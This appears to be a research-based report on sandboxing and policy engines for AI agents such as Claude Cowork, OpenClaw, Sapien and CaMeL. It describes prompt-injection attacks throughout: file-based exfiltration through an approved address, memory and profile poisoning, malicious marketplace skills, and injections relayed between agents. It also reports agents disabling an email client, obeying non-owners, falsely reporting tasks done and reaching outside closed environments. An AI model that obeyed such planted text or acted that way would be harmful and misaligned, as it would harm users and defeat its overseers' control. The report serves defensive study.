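Plain language helped people block more than half of the overreaching actions, but they still let many through. In the second group, the model had passed all seven overreaching actions to the participant, so a person approved every one that went ahead. Cutting the requests from 18 to 10 didn't make people stricter, though a session this short may not cause much fatigue.

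The people who wrote their own rules did worst because they mostly postponed the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Some may have liked the extras, since nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport. The study also involved no real money or messages, and Yan assigned some people to this group without randomising. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that office workers' own rules can replace a firm boundary.

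However, Cowork's virtual machine wouldn't have prevented most of this overreach, because it limits only the code that runs inside it, and buying a lounge pass or posting a travel update requires a connected service. Once an office worker connects a mailbox or a payment account, the permissions on that connection matter more than the isolation. Cowork does offer finer control over files, since a user can let it only read a folder, read and change files without deleting them, or read, change and delete them.

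### An approved address allows everything behind it

Outside researchers showed that an attacker could steal a user's files through Cowork while its virtual machine was working as designed. Code in the virtual machine could contact only approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service because Cowork can't run without it. The attacker could place a file in the user's folder with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. In their demonstration, Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was approved.

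Anthropic now treats each entry on the list as permission to use every function that Claude can reach at that address, including any that accept uploads. It had previously thought of the list as a set of safe places. Similarly, a company that approves GitHub's address so that an agent can download software may also have allowed the agent to post a public comment, which is how private data leaked in the GitLost demonstration.

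The fix added a credential check to the existing address check. A program inside the virtual machine now accepts only requests that carry the session's own credential, so an attacker's key no longer works. This takes more effort than keeping a list of approved addresses, because someone has to know what each approved service can do and which of those functions the agent needs.

### What isolation costs

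The safest of the three products is also the least useful for work on a user's own files. Claude.ai's container has no access to the user's computer and no workspace that lasts beyond the session, so a developer would have to upload a project and copy the results back by hand. Sandboxes on the user's computer are more useful for this work, but they need upkeep because each new task may require access to another folder or address. Cursor's agents kept retrying commands that the sandbox had blocked, until the company changed the error messages to explain which limit the agents had hit.

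Virtual machines also take time to start and use memory, and Cursor rejected them on Apple computers for both reasons. Anthropic accepted these drawbacks for Cowork, but its original design ran the whole agent inside the machine, so Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside, leaving only code execution inside. Claude can now help the user with a startup failure, and the machine still limits what the code can reach. Anthropic also moved locally installed add-on tools outside, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer, such as databases. Those tools run without the machine's protection, so a company's administrator has to decide which ones to allow.

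Isolation limits the damage an agent can do, but it also makes it harder for the employer to notice trouble while it is happening. Many firms install *endpoint detection and response* software, which watches the programs on each employee's computer for signs of an attack. This software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, because the isolation that contains Claude also blocks the monitoring. It can't monitor cloud sessions either, since they don't run on the employee's computer. Administrators can export logs of what Cowork did, but Anthropic acknowledges that reading logs afterwards isn't the same as live monitoring.

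### Testing the boundary

Anthropic found that the standard components for isolating programs, which security experts had attacked for years, held up in all three products. The weak points were in the software Anthropic had written around them, including the network guard that let Cowork's files out.

Claude Code had a similar weakness. When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported that some of the project's settings took effect before that question appeared. An attacker could put a command in those settings, and it would run as soon as a developer opened the project to review it. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the answer before reading the settings.

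Several laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, reported in 2026 that test agents had reached outside systems from environments meant to be closed, so these boundaries need testing.

Customers can do only some of that testing themselves. Anthropic has published the code for Claude Code's sandbox, so outsiders can look for gaps. Willison praised the company's account of its three products, but he complains that sandbox makers rarely document their work thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust a sandbox.

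## An always-on personal assistant with broad access

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that became popular in early 2026, can by default use almost everything on the computer where it runs, whereas Claude Cowork can open only the folders its user connects. People send OpenClaw requests through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and it can read their email, run programs and use their online accounts. It keeps running between conversations and can act without a new request. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, group it with two commercial assistants, Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark, which also take on an open-ended range of everyday tasks. OpenClaw is easier to examine because its code and documentation are public and several research teams have tested live installations.

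### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw's central component is the *gateway*, a program that stays running on the user's computer or on a rented server. It receives a message, passes it to a model of the user's choice, carries out the model's tool calls and sends back the answer. Codex works similarly, but OpenClaw can also start this loop without the user, and it keeps more information when the loop ends.

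When a stranger writes to the assistant, the gateway replies with a pairing code and ignores their messages until the owner approves the code. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked" rather than clever attacks, so this check matters a good deal. But the check doesn't cover the emails and web pages the assistant reads, and an assistant with a connected mailbox and a shell has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

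The model's commands run directly on the gateway's computer. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the sandbox is off by default and commands run without a request for approval. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) points out that every session comes with at least 15 tools, whatever the task. A request to summarise a document uses about one of them.

Users can add *skills*, each a script with a written description of how to use it. Anyone can publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. According to *VeriGrey* (2026), the second most downloaded skill lets the assistant find and install more skills by itself, so a user who adds it no longer controls which tools the assistant has.

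The model retains nothing between sessions, so OpenClaw stores memory in text files. One holds long-term notes and others hold daily logs, a profile of the user, the assistant's persona and its operating instructions. The gateway adds these files to the prompt in later sessions. The agent can rewrite any of them, including its own instructions.

OpenClaw also acts on a schedule. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, setup creates a job named "Proactive check", which by default runs every 30 minutes in the owner's main conversation. Earlier versions called this a "heartbeat", the name that most studies use. The agent can create other jobs for set times, and OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* explains that these keep running after the original conversation ends.

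### Defaults for one trusted user

OpenClaw's developers describe running commands without approval as a deliberate choice for convenience. They assume that one trusted person owns the computer, controls the assistant and accepts the consequences. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five settings, including tighter limits for users who want them. The strictest blocks all commands on the host computer. The others allow only listed commands, ask a person about unlisted ones, send unlisted ones to an automated reviewer first, or run everything.

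OpenClaw therefore offers most of the controls that developers use for coding agents, but the user has to know about them and turn them on. By default, Cowork runs in a sandbox, while OpenClaw has an unrestricted shell.

The two products become more alike once the user connects accounts, but OpenClaw's reach across those accounts is also broad. By default, an OpenClaw agent with the messaging tool can take a request in one app, such as a web chat, and send a message in another, such as a Discord channel.

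### What memory carries into later sessions

Suppose the assistant reads in an email that a supplier has changed its bank account, and saves the new number in its long-term notes. A week later, the gateway loads the notes, but not the email, into a new session, alongside preferences the user did express. The user asks the assistant to pay the supplier, and the model uses the saved number. The number may be fraudulent or an honest mistake, but unless the note records its source, nothing in the new session distinguishes it from something the user said.

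OpenClaw's standard instructions make such errors harder to trace. Its *AGENTS.md* tells the agent to review its daily logs every few days, move what seems worth keeping into long-term memory and remove outdated entries. This keeps the notes short, but a note can lose the context that would have raised doubts about it.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of this problem in *Your Agent, Their Asset*. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with live connections to Gmail and the payment service Stripe, and wrote 12 scenarios that could end in harm, such as an unauthorised refund, a leak of private data or a deleted file. In each case, they first changed something that persists between sessions, then sent a request that could trigger the harm, mostly in a separate session. They tested each of four models on 88 cases, running each case five times. They counted a case as a successful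 attack only if the agent completed the harmful action without asking for confirmation.

| Change made beforehand | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Altered memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Altered identity and instruction files | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Malicious skill added | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

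Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the architecture and not in any particular model. Every model got much worse, which supports this conclusion. But when memory was altered, Opus 4.6 carried out about half as many harmful actions as Sonnet 4.5, so the choice of model still makes a large difference, and newer models may do better.

The percentages also don't estimate how often this happens to real users. Security researchers designed the cases by hand, and the test system sent its prompts to the agent through Telegram, so the attacker's text had already passed the pairing check. The study's most informative result may be that the models accepted between 87.5% and 100% of the attempts to plant a false memory.

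An attacker can change an assistant's behaviour without access to the chat. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes one run on a live OpenClaw installation, in which a user asked the assistant to summarise four unread emails, one of them from an attacker. The assistant summarised the other three and wrote the attacker's text into the user's permanent profile. The user was working in Discord, which displayed the summary but not the change to the profile. A single run can't give a success rate, but it shows that a user can read everything the assistant sends and still miss a lasting change to its behaviour.

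Scheduled checks can have the same effect when nobody is in the conversation. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) found that misinformation from a background check could enter the shared memory and influence later sessions. OpenClaw's developers have since changed how the transcript keeps uneventful checks, so the measurements apply to an older version. But the current default check still runs in the owner's main conversation, so at least part of the concern remains.

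One remedy is to protect the memory files. When Wang and colleagues told the agent to be cautious about changing them and to wait for the owner's approval, successful malicious changes fell from 87% to 5% on average, but legitimate updates, such as noting a contact's details, fell from 100% to about 6%. Some of those updates might have gone through if an owner had been there to approve them, but the owner would then have to approve nearly every new memory, which would probably lead to the same approval fatigue as a coding agent's requests. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) proposes labelling new memories, holding them in quarantine or letting them expire before the agent uses them again. If the label recorded the memory's source, software could at least refuse to pay a bank account that the assistant knows only from an email.

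### What a standing instruction covers

Tiffany and colleagues use the request "refund the person who sent me money last week" to explain why a general-purpose agent can't have one fixed set of rules. The request defines both the task and when it is finished. Sending money is right for that request, but it is theft if the user asked only for a summary of the inbox.

A standing objective such as "keep my inbox under control" falls between these. It may or may not include paying an overdue bill. The user wrote it before the messages arrived, so it can't settle what to do about a particular one. Software can't easily recover the missing detail either. In Tiffany and colleagues' system, a model writes a new policy for each request, and they acknowledge that a vague request produces a broad policy that may permit harmful actions.

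OpenClaw's standard instructions set a general rule to fill the gap. The agent may read, organise, search the web and check calendars freely, but should ask before it runs destructive commands, sends an email, posts in public or does anything else that leaves the machine. These rules are sensible for a new assistant, but they are instructions rather than permissions, and they leave many cases unclear. Moving 300 unread messages to an archive could count as organising, even if one of them is a final demand from the tax office. Tiffany and colleagues note that agents have already emptied users' inboxes.

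The best evidence on how such agents interpret broad instructions comes from Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*. They ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, four on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and had memory, email, Discord and an unrestricted shell. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes trying to make them fail.

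Shapira and colleagues describe 11 cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. One agent had no tool for deleting email, so during a dispute about keeping information confidential, it disabled its whole email client without reliably checking that the information was gone. Confidentiality was a reasonable aim, but nobody had said how much the agent could break to achieve it. In several cases, agents reported a task as complete when the state of the computer showed that it wasn't.

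The study was exploratory and can't show how common these failures are. It also includes failed attempts, such as one in which an agent refused to help fake the sender of an email. The agents rarely took the initiative, even when told to, and usually asked for detailed instructions, though faults in the scheduling software may explain part of this. Their limited independence offers an overseer little reassurance, because Shapira and colleagues found that the agents could carry out subtasks alone but couldn't reliably recognise when a job was beyond them, which is when the owner most needs to hear from them.

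### Acting under the user's name

When a user signs the assistant in to Gmail, the assistant receives a credential that works like the user's own login. The gateway presents this credential with each request, and Gmail confirms that it is valid and sends the message from the user's address. The recipient can't tell whether the user typed the message or the assistant wrote it during a scheduled check. Gmail may keep a record of which app made the request, but that record may be missing if the assistant works through a browser where the user is already logged in.

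The assistant also may not know who is instructing it. *Agents of Chaos* describes a case in which someone posed as an agent's owner. Several people may have permission to message the same assistant. OpenClaw's developers warn that in a shared Slack workspace, any permitted sender can make the assistant use its tools, and possibly its owner's files and credentials. Keeping each person's conversations separate protects privacy but doesn't give them separate permissions. An assistant that uses its owner's access on someone else's instructions is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

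*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists a related threat, *repudiation*, in which nobody can work out which tool call or decision caused a failure. OpenClaw keeps transcripts, which may connect a payment with the message that prompted it. But they are ordinary files on the gateway's computer, where the assistant can run commands by default, so a hijacked assistant could presumably alter them.

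Giving the assistant its own accounts would solve part of the problem. For an agent shared by a company team, OpenClaw's developers recommend separate accounts and a separate computer, and they advise against signing the agent in to anyone's personal Google or Apple account. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* used their own email addresses, though setting these up took a lot of human help. An assistant that manages a personal inbox still has to read the user's mail, but it could write from its own address. Recipients would then know that the assistant had written to them, and some would be less willing to rely on its answer.

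### A request for payment in the inbox

Suppose a freelance photographer connects OpenClaw to her mailbox and to the account she uses to pay suppliers, then tells it to keep her inbox under control. At two in the morning, a scheduled check finds a message that seems to come from her printing company. It asks her to pay $480 into a new bank account by Friday. The message could be genuine, a duplicate of a bill she has already paid, or a fraud.

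She could start setting rules in advance by forbidding all payments. This rule is verifiable, she can enforce it by disconnecting the payment account, and it prevents the worst outcome. But the assistant still has to do something with the message. If it archives the bill, she may miss the deadline. If it replies to ask about the new account, the question may go to the fraudster. If it replies that the money is on its way, it makes a promise in her name. Under the standard instructions, the assistant stays quiet between 11 p.m. and 8 a.m. unless something is urgent, so it also has to judge whether a bill due on Friday is worth waking her for.

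She could write a rule for each of these choices, but her rules about bills wouldn't help if someone next asked her to release a client's pictures or move a wedding shoot. Unlike an airline's booking agent, the photographer's assistant uses one function to send every kind of reply, and the people who write to her determine the subject. The only short rule that covers every reply is that the assistant must ask her before sending anything. Most useful work on an inbox ends in a reply, so she would be approving messages all day.

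The assistant's morning summary isn't enough to check what it did, because the summary may leave out the message. She needs the full record, including the email it read, the notes it loaded, any notes it changed and the reply it sent. Someone also has to know whether she owed the printer $480. A log can prove that the assistant kept to a limit of $500, but not that she owed the money. That information is in her order for the prints, or perhaps only in her memory.

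If she wants to stop a bad payment, the payment service has to hold it until she has seen the amount, the recipient and the change of account. Once the payment has gone through, she can still move the email back from the archive, but the money may be gone. Even if she recovers it, she has to find and correct anything the assistant left behind. If it saved the new bank account in its memory, next month's payment will go to the same place, and if it created a scheduled job to pay the bill, that job will still run.

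It is also unclear who is responsible. The bank's records show a payment made with her login. She gave the assistant a vague instruction and access to her money, but a stranger may have written the request, one company supplied the model, and others wrote the gateway and the skills. A transcript that she can show is unaltered would help establish what each of them did. It wouldn't settle how they should share the loss, and the World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* acknowledges that accountability can be diffuse unless people define these roles clearly.

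### The case for broad access and the people it affects

The photographer could avoid most of this trouble with a program that only sorts her mail, but much of what she wants done involves several applications. When an airline emails her about a delayed flight, a useful assistant would check her calendar, see that she will miss a morning shoot, find the client's number and suggest a new time. If her mail sorter and calendar assistant couldn't share information, she would have to pass it between them herself. The World Economic Forum's article makes a similar argument for memory, which lets an assistant anticipate needs and continue a task without having it explained again.

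Wang and colleagues cite a count of more than 220,000 OpenClaw installations, and Sidik and Rokach cite one of more than 500,000 reachable from the internet. The counts differ enough to make both doubtful, and an installation may be only a brief trial, but there is clearly demand for such an assistant.

Consent is also a good reason not to demand the same rules for a hobbyist's assistant as for a company's. OpenClaw's developers say that no setup is "perfectly secure". Someone who installs it anyway and loses their own files has taken a risk that adults are usually free to take, like skipping a backup. An airline's customers, by contrast, have no say in how the airline sets up its booking agent.

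It doesn't cover everyone the assistant can harm. The photographer's mailbox contains her clients' addresses and messages, and those clients never agreed to let an agent read them. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent passed libellous claims on to other agents. Tiffany and colleagues mention a web agent that collected a site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails after failing to find what it was looking for.

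The malicious skills on ClawHub harmed both owners and outsiders. Security companies found hundreds of them in early 2026, and the marketplace introduced automatic scanning. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, still found five that were available between February and May. Some installed software that steals data. Another posed as a financial adviser and sent users to links that earned its publisher a commission. A fifth had agents pool cryptocurrency in its publisher's wallet, which let the publisher buy a new token cheaply before its public launch. Outside buyers could mistake the agents' activity for real demand and lose their money when the publisher sold. OpenClaw banned the accounts and deleted the skills after Unit 42 reported them.

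The owners had agreed to install a skill, but not to what it did, and the outside buyers hadn't installed anything. Consent is weaker still when the assistant chooses its own skills. It seems fair to let users risk their own files and money, but to expect firmer limits on what their assistants send, publish or buy, because other people bear some of the harm. The photographer could let the assistant read and sort her mail and draft replies, while she sends them herself and keeps the payment login out of its reach. Replies would no longer go out overnight, and her clients' private messages would still be exposed to any skill she installs on the same computer.

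## Policy engines that limit general agents

The photographer might ask her assistant to do more than any short list of rules could cover, but a single request is usually much narrower. To "refund the person who sent me money last week", the assistant only has to read her recent transactions and make one payment. A *policy engine* is software outside the model that applies stated rules to allow, block or escalate each proposed action. If the engine could load new rules for every request, a general-purpose agent might be as limited as a bounded agent during that request. Three designs from 2025 and 2026 attempt something like this, and researchers have measured how many attacks they stop and how many ordinary tasks they disrupt.

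### Why checking one action at a time fails

A policy engine that judges each action separately can't provide the limits a general agent needs. If an agent is permitted both to read customer files and to email people outside the company, the engine would miss a leak in which the agent reads a file and then emails its contents to an outsider.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) show in *Governed Individuation* why an action can do harm even when the operator has granted every permission it uses. They describe the authority an action uses as a set of capabilities, such as reading secrets or using the network, and the operator's limit as the set of capabilities granted. If the operator has granted both of these, an action that uses both is within the limit, but the flow of secret data to the network causes harm. The engine therefore has to treat that flow as a separate capability, which the operator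 can withhold while granting the other two.

A company could also try to list every sequence of actions and mark the harmful ones. An agent that takes five steps with four tools can call them in 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences, which a person could review in about 17 hours at one minute each. With forty tools and twenty steps, there are 40²⁰ sequences, or about 1.1 × 10³². These counts leave out the arguments of each call, such as an email's recipient and text, which can be anything.

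A single rule can cover a whole class of paths, which makes listing them unnecessary. For example, a rule might prohibit an agent from sending anything outside the company once it has read a customer file. The rule applies however many steps come between the reading and the sending. The engine only has to track whether the agent has read a customer file, even if the agent has forty tools.

Such a rule also restricts the agent less than withdrawing a permission does. Suppose the four tools are the customer files, external email, a calendar and a calculator. The rule leaves 648 of the 1,024 sequences available, while removing the email tool would leave only 243.

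### A formal policy for the customer file

Kaptein and colleagues, whose company Kyvvu is developing a policy engine, define a policy as a function:

`π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]`

Here `π_j` is one of the organisation's policies. `A` identifies the agent, including its registered purpose and risk class. `P_i` is the path so far (the first `i` steps with their inputs and outputs), and `s*` is the action the agent proposes next. `Σ` is a record that the engine keeps across all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the proposed action would break the policy. It must be deterministic so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the decision.

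For the customer file, the policy returns 1 if `s*` sends data outside the company and `P_i` includes reading a customer file but no human approval. Otherwise it returns 0. If an agent checks the calendar and then opens a customer's file, both steps score 0 because neither sends data outside the company. If it then proposes an email to an outside accountant, that step scores 1, and the engine can hold the email until someone approves it. The approval is then added to `P_i`, so the same email scores 0.

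As written, the policy would let every later email through after one approval. The policy's author could prevent this by tying each approval to one exact message, as Sankar and colleagues did for their service agents. The policy also misses a leak in which one agent reads the file and another sends the email, unless the engine records the read in `Σ` and the policy checks `Σ`.

This function includes ordinary access control, as a special case that ignores the path, but not instructions in the prompt.

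A policy can also return a value between 0 and 1, for example a higher one for more sensitive data. The engine combines the scores of all policies into the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

`v = 1 − (1 − π_1)(1 − π_2)…(1 − π_n)`

Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of about 0.65, so the engine might block an action that no single policy would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise companies to log a new policy's scores for a while before enforcing it. They also note that nobody has enough data yet to check whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a violation. For now, policies that return only 0 or 1 are easier to trust.

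The customer-file policy has two other weaknesses. First, it tracks the order of the agent's steps, not where the text of an email came from. If the agent opened a customer file an hour ago, the engine will hold even an unrelated email. Second, the policy works only if the engine can detect each step. If the agent writes a script that reads the file and sends it, the engine may record only one step, running the script.

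Qin and colleagues state the second weakness explicitly. Their mathematical guarantee holds only if the engine never understates what an action will do, and they say nobody has solved this for arbitrary shell commands and generated scripts. In their test with 32 disguised attacks, a filter that checked names and keywords let 75% through. A monitor that tracked the code's effects as it ran let none through, but 32 attacks are too few to establish that it misses nothing.

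### Rules that refer to earlier steps

Sapien, the engine that Tiffany and colleagues built at Google, has a model write a policy for each request before the agent starts work. This model receives only the request and the descriptions of the tools, so an attacker's email can't influence it. Software then checks each of the agent's tool calls against the policy.

For the refund, the policy would require the agent to list the transactions first. The agent could then send money only to someone who had paid the user in the past week, and only the amount that person had paid. The model can write this policy before anyone knows who the person is, because the policy refers to the result of an earlier step. A list of permitted tools would have to allow a payment of any amount to anyone.

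Some requests don't reveal what the agent will need to do. If the user asks it to do the tasks on an online to-do list, the initial policy allows it only to fetch that page and leaves the remaining rules to be filled in. Once the agent has the page, the model writes those rules based on the listed tasks. When code can't check a condition, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the policy can send a single yes-or-no question to another model. Even if an attacker fools that model, the policy still limits who can receive the email.

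When Sapien blocks a call, it returns the failed condition to the agent instead of asking the user, so it doesn't add to approval fatigue. On long tasks, agents found an acceptable alternative within one retry for 84% of blocked calls.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack, and they paired each task with several goals an attacker might have. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks across 32 applications. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. For comparison, they had a model write a plain list of permitted tools for each request.

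| Test | Attacks per model | Stopped by a tool list | Stopped by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 82.7% to 86.8% | 93.2% to 95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 | 22.5% to 35.0% | 62.5% to 85.0% |

The tool list does well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. For Toolathlon, the team wrote attacks that use the same tools as the task. This is a harder test and probably closer to what a determined attacker would do. Sapien stopped about twice as many of these attacks as the tool list did, but with Gemini 3.8 Flash about a third still got through.

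Most of the successful attacks changed what the agent wrote, not which tool calls it made. In one, the agent was asked to compile interview feedback into a file, and the attacker wanted to change a candidate's rejection to a strong recommendation. The agent is allowed to write to that file, and no fixed rule can check whether the text is correct.

Sapien also makes some legitimate tasks fail, usually because the model that writes the policy can't see the data. One policy required a booking at the "London Luxury Hotel", the name the user had given, but the database listed it as "London Luxury". Writing the policy also takes time. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without, an increase of 24%. On AgentDojo's short tasks, the average rose from 12–62 seconds, depending on the model, to 66–144 seconds. A user might accept that for a two-minute job, but waiting a minute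 before the agent looks up a bank balance would be annoying.

These results come from agents with mostly narrow tools. AgentDojo has no tool that runs arbitrary code. On Toolathlon, the team disabled Python execution for every agent it compared, and required Sapien's policies to restrict which terminal commands the agent could run. A rule can't limit what a page of code will do as easily as it can limit the recipient and amount of a payment. Sapien therefore makes it safer to give an agent a wide range of tasks, as long as the agent does them through functions with clear arguments.

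### A smaller set of tools for each type of task

AgentWarden, which Sidik and Rokach built for OpenClaw, applies a simpler restriction. A small model reads the user's first message and assigns the session to one of six types: summarising, reading files, web research, writing code, email or unknown. The system shows the agent only the tools for that type and disables the others. For a summary, this reduces 15 tools to four, none of which can run commands. A second component checks every call the agent makes and always blocks shell commands and attempts to start further agents.

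In one test, Sidik and Rokach gave an OpenClaw agent 100 hostile requests, such as an instruction to ignore its rules and run a command. AgentWarden blocked 38, the model refused 54, and the other eight led to no dangerous call.

AgentWarden was much less effective on AgentDojo. On the same 949 pairs of tasks and attacks that Tiffany and colleagues used, planted instructions succeeded 90.3% of the time without AgentWarden and 88.9% with it. Its restrictions may have been too coarse for these attacks, which misuse ordinary payment and messaging functions. Knowing that a session is about email isn't enough to tell which email the user wants to send. Sidik and Rokach give a different explanation, that the attacks arrive in the text that tools return, while AgentWarden checks the calls an agent makes. That seems less likely, because an instruction to steal money still has to end in a payment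 call, which AgentWarden could have blocked. The tool lists in Tiffany and colleagues' test did far better, probably because a model wrote a new one for each request. The two studies measured success differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Sidik and Rokach also tried to teach the system which tools each type of task needs, by trial and error in a simulation that rewarded finished tasks and penalised unused tools. Both trained versions offered only a memory search, whatever the task, so the system falls back on hand-written settings. The six task types are also hand-made, and a request to check a delayed flight, look at the calendar and write to a client belongs to several of them.

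The checks added about a third of a second per call on AgentDojo. In a separate run of 500 tasks, they wrongly blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write a file, out of 447 calls. A more serious problem appeared when the team connected AgentWarden to DeepAgents, another agent framework. A DeepAgents component ran shell commands without sending them through the checkpoint and returned real files from the computer.

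### A plan written before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, restricts the agent more tightly. It builds on Willison's proposal to divide the agent's work between two models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program that sets out every step. The reader handles emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the tool calls.

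Suppose a manager asks the agent to send Julie a summary of the job applicants on Slack. The planner writes a program that fetches the applicants' records, has the reader summarise them, and sends the result to Julie. In one record, the applicant has hidden an instruction to email everything to a stranger. The instruction may distort the summary, but it can't cause the email to be sent, because the reader can't send email and the attack can't add a step to the program.

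CaMeL can also track data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of the system, explains that each value carries a label recording its source and who may read it. Before each call, the software checks these labels against the operator's policies. If only staff may read a customer file, the software can block an email that sends its contents to an outsider but still allow the email about lunch. A rule that checks only the order of the steps might block both.

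*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, which used a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents and left the data policies off. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Two older models account for most of the improvement. With GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro from 24.6% to 0.4%. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL.

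This test shows no security benefit from CaMeL for a user of GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks adapted to the model would succeed more often than these fixed ones, and cite a large trial in which every leading model failed at least sometimes. The case for using CaMeL with a strong model depends on that risk and, as with the airline's checks, on what an operator can promise in advance.

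CaMeL needs more preparation than the other two designs. The planner writes code for data it hasn't seen, so someone has to document the exact format of what each tool returns. Someone also has to write the data policies. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), this takes expert knowledge and there is no automatic way to derive the policies.

### What later work found about CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL, which protects one agent, can fail when agents work together. They gave the request about job applicants to three agents, each running CaMeL. The first coordinated the work, the second queried the database and the third sent messages. The coordinator included the summary in the text of its request to the third agent. That agent's planner treated the whole text, including the part the attacker had hidden in the database, as an instruction from its user, and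 wrote a program that also emailed the data to an outside address.

Each agent had worked as designed, but untrusted text had become a trusted instruction as it passed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this can happen in any such group if at least one tool returns untrusted data. They prevent it by sending instructions and data between agents separately, so that the data never reaches the receiving planner. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded on any of the five models.

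In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found smaller gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a program changes it in a step that depends on a secret. If the program skips that step, the variable gets no label, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the secret. A program could use this to email out whether a bank balance is above some amount. The planner would have to write such a program, and untrusted text isn't supposed to reach the planner, so this probably matters less in practice than the failure between agents. It still shows that CaMeL's tracking, which its developers have not proved complete, misses some leaks.

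CaMeL's planner can also undo the separation by accident. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran this task with the data policies off, the planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so that it could carry out whatever instructions the file contained. An attacker's text in the file could then direct the agent just as the user's request could.

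### What stronger guarantees cost

The engines that promise more tend to leave more tasks unfinished:

| Engine | What it is meant to ensure | Test | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWarden | The agent uses only the tools for the type of task | AgentDojo, 97 tasks | 87 instead of 88 |
| Sapien | Calls follow a policy that a model wrote for the request | AgentDojo, 97 tasks, four models | 1 to 5 fewer, depending on the model |
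| Sapien | The same | Toolathlon, 20 tasks on each of four models | 43 instead of 45, out of 80 |
| CaMeL without data policies | Untrusted text can't add a step | AssetOpsBench, 112 tasks, five models | 21.6 percentage points lower on average |
| CaMeL with data policies | Untrusted text can't add a step, and data goes only where the policies allow | AgentDojo banking, 16 tasks run three times | 18 of 48, about half as many as without the policies |

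The tests differ too much for an exact ranking. AssetOpsBench, for example, uses multi-step professional tasks in which one agent delegates to four others, and the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost only 13.4 points on it. Better planners seem to lose less performance under CaMeL's restrictions, so that loss may keep shrinking.

It will be harder to reduce the number of tasks that the data policies prevent agents from finishing. When Garby and colleagues switched these policies on, every attack in the completed runs failed, but the number of finished tasks fell to 18 of 48 on both models they tried. They report a similar result for TypeGuard, which enforces comparable policies by a different method and finished 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and eight with them. TypeGuard's developers observe that many of these tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would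 admit". For example, if a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the file's contents have to determine the payment, which a strict policy is designed to prevent.

An agent can complete most of these tasks if it is allowed to trust particular data. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, whose planner can mark a piece of untrusted data as trusted when the request requires it. Randori finished about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL also failed on this task in its original tests. Sapien has the same weakness, since an attacker who can edit the user's to-do list can add a task to the policy.

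In these cases the user has told the agent to follow a document, and the engine cannot detect that someone else has rewritten it. A person who remembers the real bill might notice the change, so the agent could show the user the amount and recipient and ask for one approval before it pays.

### Who writes the policy

Everything so far assumes that someone has written a good policy for the task. A model, the user, or the organisation that runs the agent could write it.

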